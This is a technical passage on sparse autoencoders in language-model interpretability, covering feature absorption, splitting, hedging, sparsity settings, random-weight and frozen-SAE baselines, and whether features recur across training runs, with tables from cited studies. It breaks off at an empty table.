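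Another dictionary has an elephant latent that points halfway between the two directions, along (a + e)/√2. With an activation of √2, or 1.41, this latent reconstructs a + e. The reconstruction is just as good, but L1 is 1.41 instead of 2 and only one latent is active. The animal latent now has to stay off for elephants, or the reconstruction would include "animal" twice.

The encoder can do this by giving the animal latent the weights a − e. This gives 1 for an animal without its own latent, such as a tapir, and 1 − 1 = 0 for an elephant, so the latent now represents "animals except elephants". Researchers call this absorption, because the elephant latent has absorbed the animal direction. The exception for elephants is an artifact of the loss, since the network still represents elephants as animals.

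Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the elephant latent point along e + δa, rescaled to length 1, with δ between 0 and 1. The total activation on "elephant" is then

L1 = (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

where the first part is the animal latent and the second is the elephant latent. The total falls steadily as δ rises:

| δ | Animal latent | Elephant latent | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
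| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and proved a version of this result. In their proof, the dictionary's directions can change length, so L1 falls from 2 to 1. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually fix the directions at length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty just by lengthening the directions and reducing the activations.

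A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still lowers its reconstruction error by freeing one of its k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption both in SAEs with an L1 penalty and in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial features.

The general latent doesn't always switch off completely when the specific feature is also present. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent typically had an activation of about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the activation fell only to 0.67.

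### Absorption of first letters

Measuring absorption in a real network requires a feature that researchers can check for in any word, so Chanin and colleagues used first letters. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations on that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the most similar latent in each of a set of SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published collection. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

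In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that were on S words) and recall (the share of S words it activated on), was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead.

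Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the S direction. Its cosine similarity to the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually activates, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the S direction from the latent.

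The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its first letter are off and one other latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, affects the answer far more than any other. Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

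*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 on the same first-letter tasks for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. It also gives a clear example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent.

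The symptom of absorption is a latent that is usually right when it activates but misses some cases for no obvious reason. Researchers often interpret a latent from the examples that activate it most, which don't include the cases it misses. Finding the missed cases requires labelled examples that the latent should detect. Checking for them is especially important if someone wants to use the latent to monitor a model for bias or deception.

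Another clue is a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. In the elephant example, the animal latent's decoder direction is a, but its encoder weights are a − e. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption, although it can have other causes.

### Splitting and combining features

If "elephant" can absorb "animal", so can "dog", "horse" and any other animal common enough to have its own latent. In a large dictionary, the general latent may respond only to rare animals, or it may disappear. Researchers call it feature splitting when several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a general one from a smaller SAE. In an early example from Bricken and colleagues, a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

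Chanin and colleagues tested for splitting by training a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. In one SAE, adding a second latent for the letter L raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. One of the two latents responded to capital L and the other to lowercase l. A split like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to identify and a probe on them together can recover the general feature. But a person looking for a single "starts with L" latent would not find one.

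An SAE can also combine features that occur independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, L1 falls from 2 to 1.41, as in the elephant example.

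The larger dictionary then has no latent for "blue". Its latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" both contain the blue direction, so they have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Many pairs of similar directions can therefore indicate that an SAE has combined features, even if each latent is easy to interpret.

### Mixed features in a narrow dictionary

Reducing the number of latents makes absorption and splitting less common but causes another problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When two related features have only one latent between them, that latent mixes them. Mixing them lowers the reconstruction error, so hedging can happen even without a sparsity penalty.

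Suppose an SAE has only one latent. "Animal" appears without "elephant" on 30% of tokens and with it on 10%. If the latent points exactly along a, it reconstructs "animal" perfectly and misses "elephant", for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts 17° towards e, it represents neither feature exactly, but the average error drops to 0.07 because the error on elephants falls by more than the error on other animals rises.

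Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on pairs of artificial features with different relationships:

- When one feature implied the other, the latent mixed them, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't help.
- When the features merely tended to occur together, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing.
- When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second one, whatever the penalty.
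- When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction contained some of the missing feature.

With two latents, the SAE learned the correct features in both cases where the features were correlated but neither implied the other. Real SAEs probably have too few latents to represent all of a network's features, and most of those features are likely to be somewhat correlated with others.

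To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy on the same text without the extra latents. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose some of the directions that the new latents represent. They measured this change in the decoder, because absorption mainly affects the general latent's encoder, and subtracted the result for random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still above zero with 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

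In one case, a single latent the researchers added came to represent CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to those files. This old latent had apparently contained part of the CSS feature.

Hedging is hard to see in a latent's strongest examples because the main feature still dominates them. It is easier to see in weak activations on related topics and in a direction that changes when the dictionary gets larger.

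### Wrong features from the wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. They trained SAEs with 50 latents and different values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. At 5, every latent contained parts of other features. At 18, some latents were mixed, but many were correct.

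With an L0 of 5, a correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the features usually present. A latent can recover some of them by including part of each feature that often occurs with its own feature. It can also include a negative amount of features that rarely occur with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, which has no sensible interpretation.

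The incorrect SAE had an MSE of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while one with the correct dictionary had 4.88. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary with an L0 slightly too low, 1.8 instead of 2, and the latents moved away from the correct features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. This comparison could make a method that recovered a network's true features look worse than existing methods.

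When latents mix features, their directions tend to overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average size of the cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all pairs i and j

With the artificial features, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c_dec began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents were most accurate near that point. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

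An L0 of 200 isn't necessarily right for every purpose. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value also varied by letter, and the latent for Z did best at the lowest L0 tested. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct value.

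### Assumptions about the shape of a concept

So far, we have treated each feature as a single direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE is built on the assumption that concepts have a certain shape in activation space, and can miss concepts with a different shape.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE activates when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, so the boundary between "on" and "off" is flat. The latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent activates only if it is among the k strongest, so the region where it activates also depends on the other latents. These regions are wedges that fan out from a point, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, as if all concepts had the same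 number of dimensions.

| SAE | Region where a latent is active | Concepts that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | A set of wedges | Those that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |

Real concepts may not fit these assumptions. Earlier work found that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and that an activation's strength, as well as its direction, can carry meaning.

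Hindupur and colleagues first trained SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 for one near the origin.

The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all cases. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which can also vary the number of latents.

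*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, goes further and argues that a latent will never activate for a concept that doesn't fit its SAE's assumptions. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because the ReLU latents did activate for the cluster near the origin, along with other clusters. Several latents together might still identify a concept that no single latent isolates. Flat boundaries can also separate many more arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions than in two, so the problem is probably less severe in real networks than in the first experiment.

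Some evidence also comes from trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse than an SAE designed for more flexible shapes, and their best L0 differed between parts of speech.

### Repairs and their costs

**Matryoshka SAEs.** A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the latents of the next smaller one. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each has to rebuild the activation without the latents outside it, and the loss adds their errors:

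loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose "animal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "elephant" comes later. If the animal latent switched off for elephants, the smallest dictionary would lose the animal direction and its error would rise. This discourages absorption, while the later latents can still represent specific animals.

At an L0 of 40, the method greatly reduced absorption and splitting, with a slightly worse reconstruction:

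| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Standard | About 50% longer |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without affecting others, but their smallest dictionaries are narrow enough to cause hedging, according to Chanin and colleagues. Hedging adds some of "elephant" to the animal latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. With five dictionaries, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step down in size improved several scores, including the accuracy of probes that used a few latents. Higher weights did better on one test of removing misleading correlations, and Chanin and colleagues don't expect a single setting to work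 for every feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting the dictionary also doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

**Choosing L0 with c_dec.** Using c_dec requires no labels, which helps with networks trained on biology or chemistry, where tests for known concepts may not exist. The main drawback is having to train SAEs at many values of L0. The result also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low, because c_dec sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of higher values.

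It seems safer to start training with an L0 that is too high than one that is too low. SAEs that started at 20 and gradually moved to the correct value of 11 still learned the right features, but those that started at 2 did not fully recover. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct L0 for a wide range of penalty weights, although only the experiments with artificial features could confirm this.

**SAEs for other shapes.** Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares each activation x with a set of learned points wᵢ instead of directions:

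code = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax turns these scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and sets the low ones to zero, so the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster and for the parts of speech. Its latents were also the best for recognising the subject of a photograph from the activations of DINOv2, an image model.

SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Its latents can become too specific, and the experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, such as different parts of speech. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses curved concepts, such as a circle, to compare SAEs based on directions with SAEs based on points. A direction-based SAE needs a group of latents that together span the space containing the curve, while a point-based SAE can place landmarks along it.

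*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. This can help when one concept is a more specific version of another, but the encoder has to compute the latents in sequence rather than all at once.

### Whether there is a correct level of detail

Calling a feature split or merged implies there is a correct way to divide up the activations. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find such a division, which they call a canonical set of units. The set would have to be unique and complete, and its units would have to be atomic, meaning they can't be broken into smaller ones.

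Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE for GPT-2 was complete by adding latents from a larger one, one at a time. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error because they contained information the smaller SAE had missed. Others raised it because the smaller SAE already represented the same thing. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

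To find out whether latents are atomic, researchers trained another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included ones for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part suggests that the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

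The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The parts it finds may not be atomic either, because its own sparsity limit could also cause it to combine features.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever works best for the task. A merged elephant latent, for example, works well for finding mentions of elephants, and "animal" can still be recovered from the animal and elephant latents together. But the animal latent alone would be a poor choice for removing every mention of animals, because it would miss elephants.

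Bussmann and colleagues are more optimistic about repairing SAEs and regard absorption and splitting as results of short-sighted training objectives that simple changes can correct. The two positions are compatible, because a Matryoshka SAE can keep "animal" and "elephant" in the same dictionary even if neither is the one correct level of detail. Having both in the dictionary doesn't show whether the network itself uses the general feature, the specific one or both. Testing that requires changing each feature and measuring the effect on the output.

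## Comparing recovered features with random and repeated baselines

Measuring a feature's effect on the output takes separate work for each latent. Two kinds of control take less work and can first show how much of a dictionary would have appeared anyway. One replaces the network's weights, or part of the SAE, with random numbers. The other retrains the SAE from a different initialization or on different data.

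### Networks with random weights

Whatever an SAE finds in a network with random weights must come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE's own training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

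- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token.
- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- **Untrained:** the model's actual weights before training began.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

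They then automatically scored 100 latents from each SAE for interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to judge which marked tokens in further passages match the latent's real activations. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest chess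 differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the input.

One measure did separate trained from random networks. It is the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent:

H = −Σ π(v) log₂ π(v)

Here π(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, entropy tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer even though its latents had no meaning that a description could capture.

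Random networks can produce latents that are easy to describe because text is already sparse. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still recover them. In the noise control, a word no longer has a consistent vector, so the sparsity of text doesn't carry over to the activations. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers may also make activations sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

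A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. The SAE may still have done so, since a trained network may well use a direction for a single word. To check an individual latent, a researcher could run the trained and random networks on the same text and look in the random network's dictionary for a latent with nearly the same activations. If there is one, the input alone can account for when the latent activates.

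How researchers choose the SAE's training data can also change the scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with a method that picks the activations farthest from those already chosen, which favours unusually large ones. The second method gave higher automatic interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions.

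### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Randomising the network tests what the network learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what the SAE learned, by keeping the network trained and freezing parts of the SAE at random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust a latent's threshold and direction but not the pattern it responds to.
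- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they started.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Probe" is the accuracy of a linear probe that uses the one or five latents most relevant to a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing scores 0.5. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success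 at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe, 1 latent | Probe, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

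Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, whichever frozen version did best in each comparison trailed the trained SAE by only 3% to 8% when the probe used five latents. But in the table, the frozen decoder trails by 6% and the soft-frozen decoder by 15%. Because guessing scores 0.5, the 6% gap is about 15% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The frozen decoder, which was the best frozen version at probing, was also far behind at causal editing. In 30 comparisons with frozen versions, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance every time, better single-latent probing 21 times and better causal editing 20 times.

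The causal editing test is weak in some settings. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact intact. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance, and probes trained on its features did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

None of the frozen versions is completely random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when to activate each latent, and the descriptions and probes depend only on those activations. Soft-frozen directions can also change substantially. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the largest possible new component fell to 0.31. Explained variance dropped from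 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so those two scores depend little on how far the directions can move.

All the frozen SAEs received activations from a trained network, and those activations contain information about the concepts. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Good scores from a frozen SAE therefore show that the benchmark can't confirm that an SAE has found the network's features, not that the network has none. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

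### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

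When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they found were nearly all among the most common, as expected if the gain from a latent is proportional to how often its feature appears.

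This test may be harder than the real problem in one respect, because its active features interfere with each other more. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce interference of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45, almost half the size of a feature. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives 0.26. The test is easier in another respect, because its features occur independently. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

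TopK's advantage on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of a TopK SAE stayed competitive with the trained one. Success on artificial data is therefore only a weak reason to trust a method on a real network. There is still good reason to doubt a method that fails on artificial data even when every setting is correct.

### Repeating the training from a new random start

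If the features belong to the network, an SAE should find them again when trained with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

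Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Two runs of an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents.

Overlap between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a higher k, and rose when they trained longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations also cause some of the disagreement between runs.

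Some latents that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

Published match rates vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents matched across seeds, in models that included Gemma 3 and Llama. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a latent in GPT-2 had a match in about 75% of other runs on average. These studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, and a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

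### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, which let them estimate how often each latent recurs. About 52% were "stable", meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", with a match in at most 5%.

Removing stable latents affected explained variance and the network's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though four unstable latents were removed for every stable one. This ratio was chosen because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, such as one for words beginning with "Tro", but in only 11% of those for stable latents.

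The directions of unstable latents lie mostly in a lower-dimensional region that is much the same in every run, so these latents aren't simply noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and pointed the other 80 in general directions. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Because a plane has only two dimensions, SAEs can divide it among their latents in many ways that work about equally well. When a latent fails to recur, its exact direction is in doubt, but the network may still represent something in that region. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent.

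The choice of SAE has a large effect on recurrence:

| SAE for GPT-2 | Average L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The network is the same in every row, so a higher rate of recurrence can come from the loss alone. A loss that strongly favours one solution will lead to that solution every time, whether or not it is right. Absorption, for example, could recur in every run because the loss rewards it.

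Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents.

The study's most informative experiment repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most were unstable, although many still had high interpretability scores. In this setting, recurrence revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the scores might not have shown.

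In other cases, recurrence can still come from the data alone. A common word has the same embedding every time it appears, even in a random network, so repeated runs may all find a latent for that word. The random-network result suggests this accounts for little of the recurrence in GPT-2, but that result covers only one kind of model.

### Whether more data makes features reproducible

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was usually close to that of the 500-million-token SAE after 25 million tokens. The features needed more training to stabilize, as the results for Gemma-2-2B show. These results give the percentage of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

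| Training tokens | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

A looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder weights match a latent to the same partner, gave much higher figures. At 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK latents met this standard when compared with the largest run, but the paired directions were usually not similar enough to count as shared. In one such pair from an SAE with an L1 penalty, one latent responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Agreement on a partner therefore doesn't establish that two runs found the same feature.

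These figures don't measure agreement between different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Starting from the same weights could explain part of the agreement. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from longer training. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also states that each activation was used only once.

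More training makes latents more consistent across seeds, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers a more optimistic account of the differences between SAEs. It assumes that a network has a fixed set of M feature directions and that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of them. It also assumes that no small group of directions nearly cancels out and that the inputs cover every combination of K features.

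Under these assumptions, they proved that no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some inputs. They call the original features "atomic" because the activations can't be divided up more efficiently.

Peng and colleagues proved that a good SAE with the right sparsity but only m latents, fewer than M, still recovers a feature if

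p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it covers only about 100 features for a dictionary of 10,000, even if C is 1. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

On this theory, larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

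- **Common features should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs.
- **SAEs trained on different texts should share features.** Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same pairs of datasets shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%.
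- **Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** In tests on word prefixes, places and species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at recovering features at every level.

The last prediction is surprising because general latents often disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues found that they can return. In the smallest SAE, the latent for words starting with "a" detected 96% of words starting with "ab". It detected 24% with 2,048 latents and 95% with 131,072. The researchers had allowed more active latents in the larger SAEs. When they allowed the same number in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared, so too low an L0 may have caused it.

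The theory is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results if most of the disagreement between runs concerns rare features. They found that the most frequently active latents tended to recur in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, though with many exceptions. They also found that larger dictionaries overlap less, which is compatible with the theory because the percentage of shared latents can fall while their number grows.

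The evidence so far doesn't establish that atomic features exist. Any method that reliably finds common patterns first could satisfy the first two predictions, although principal component analysis did poorly on the second. Repeating the tests on an embedding model with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts. Peng and colleagues also suggest testing the theory on the internal activations of language models, where most of the evidence of instability comes from.

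They also compared the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents for one model, including latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings, had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher with those of a latent for the other. These matches are harder to attribute to one network or one SAE. But both models processed the same texts, so the matches may partly reflect which subjects people write about.

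### What passing and failing mean

In the table, a trained SAE passes a random baseline if it clearly outperforms the baseline, and a latent passes a repetition if it recurs.

| Control | Passing means | Failing means |
|---|---|---|
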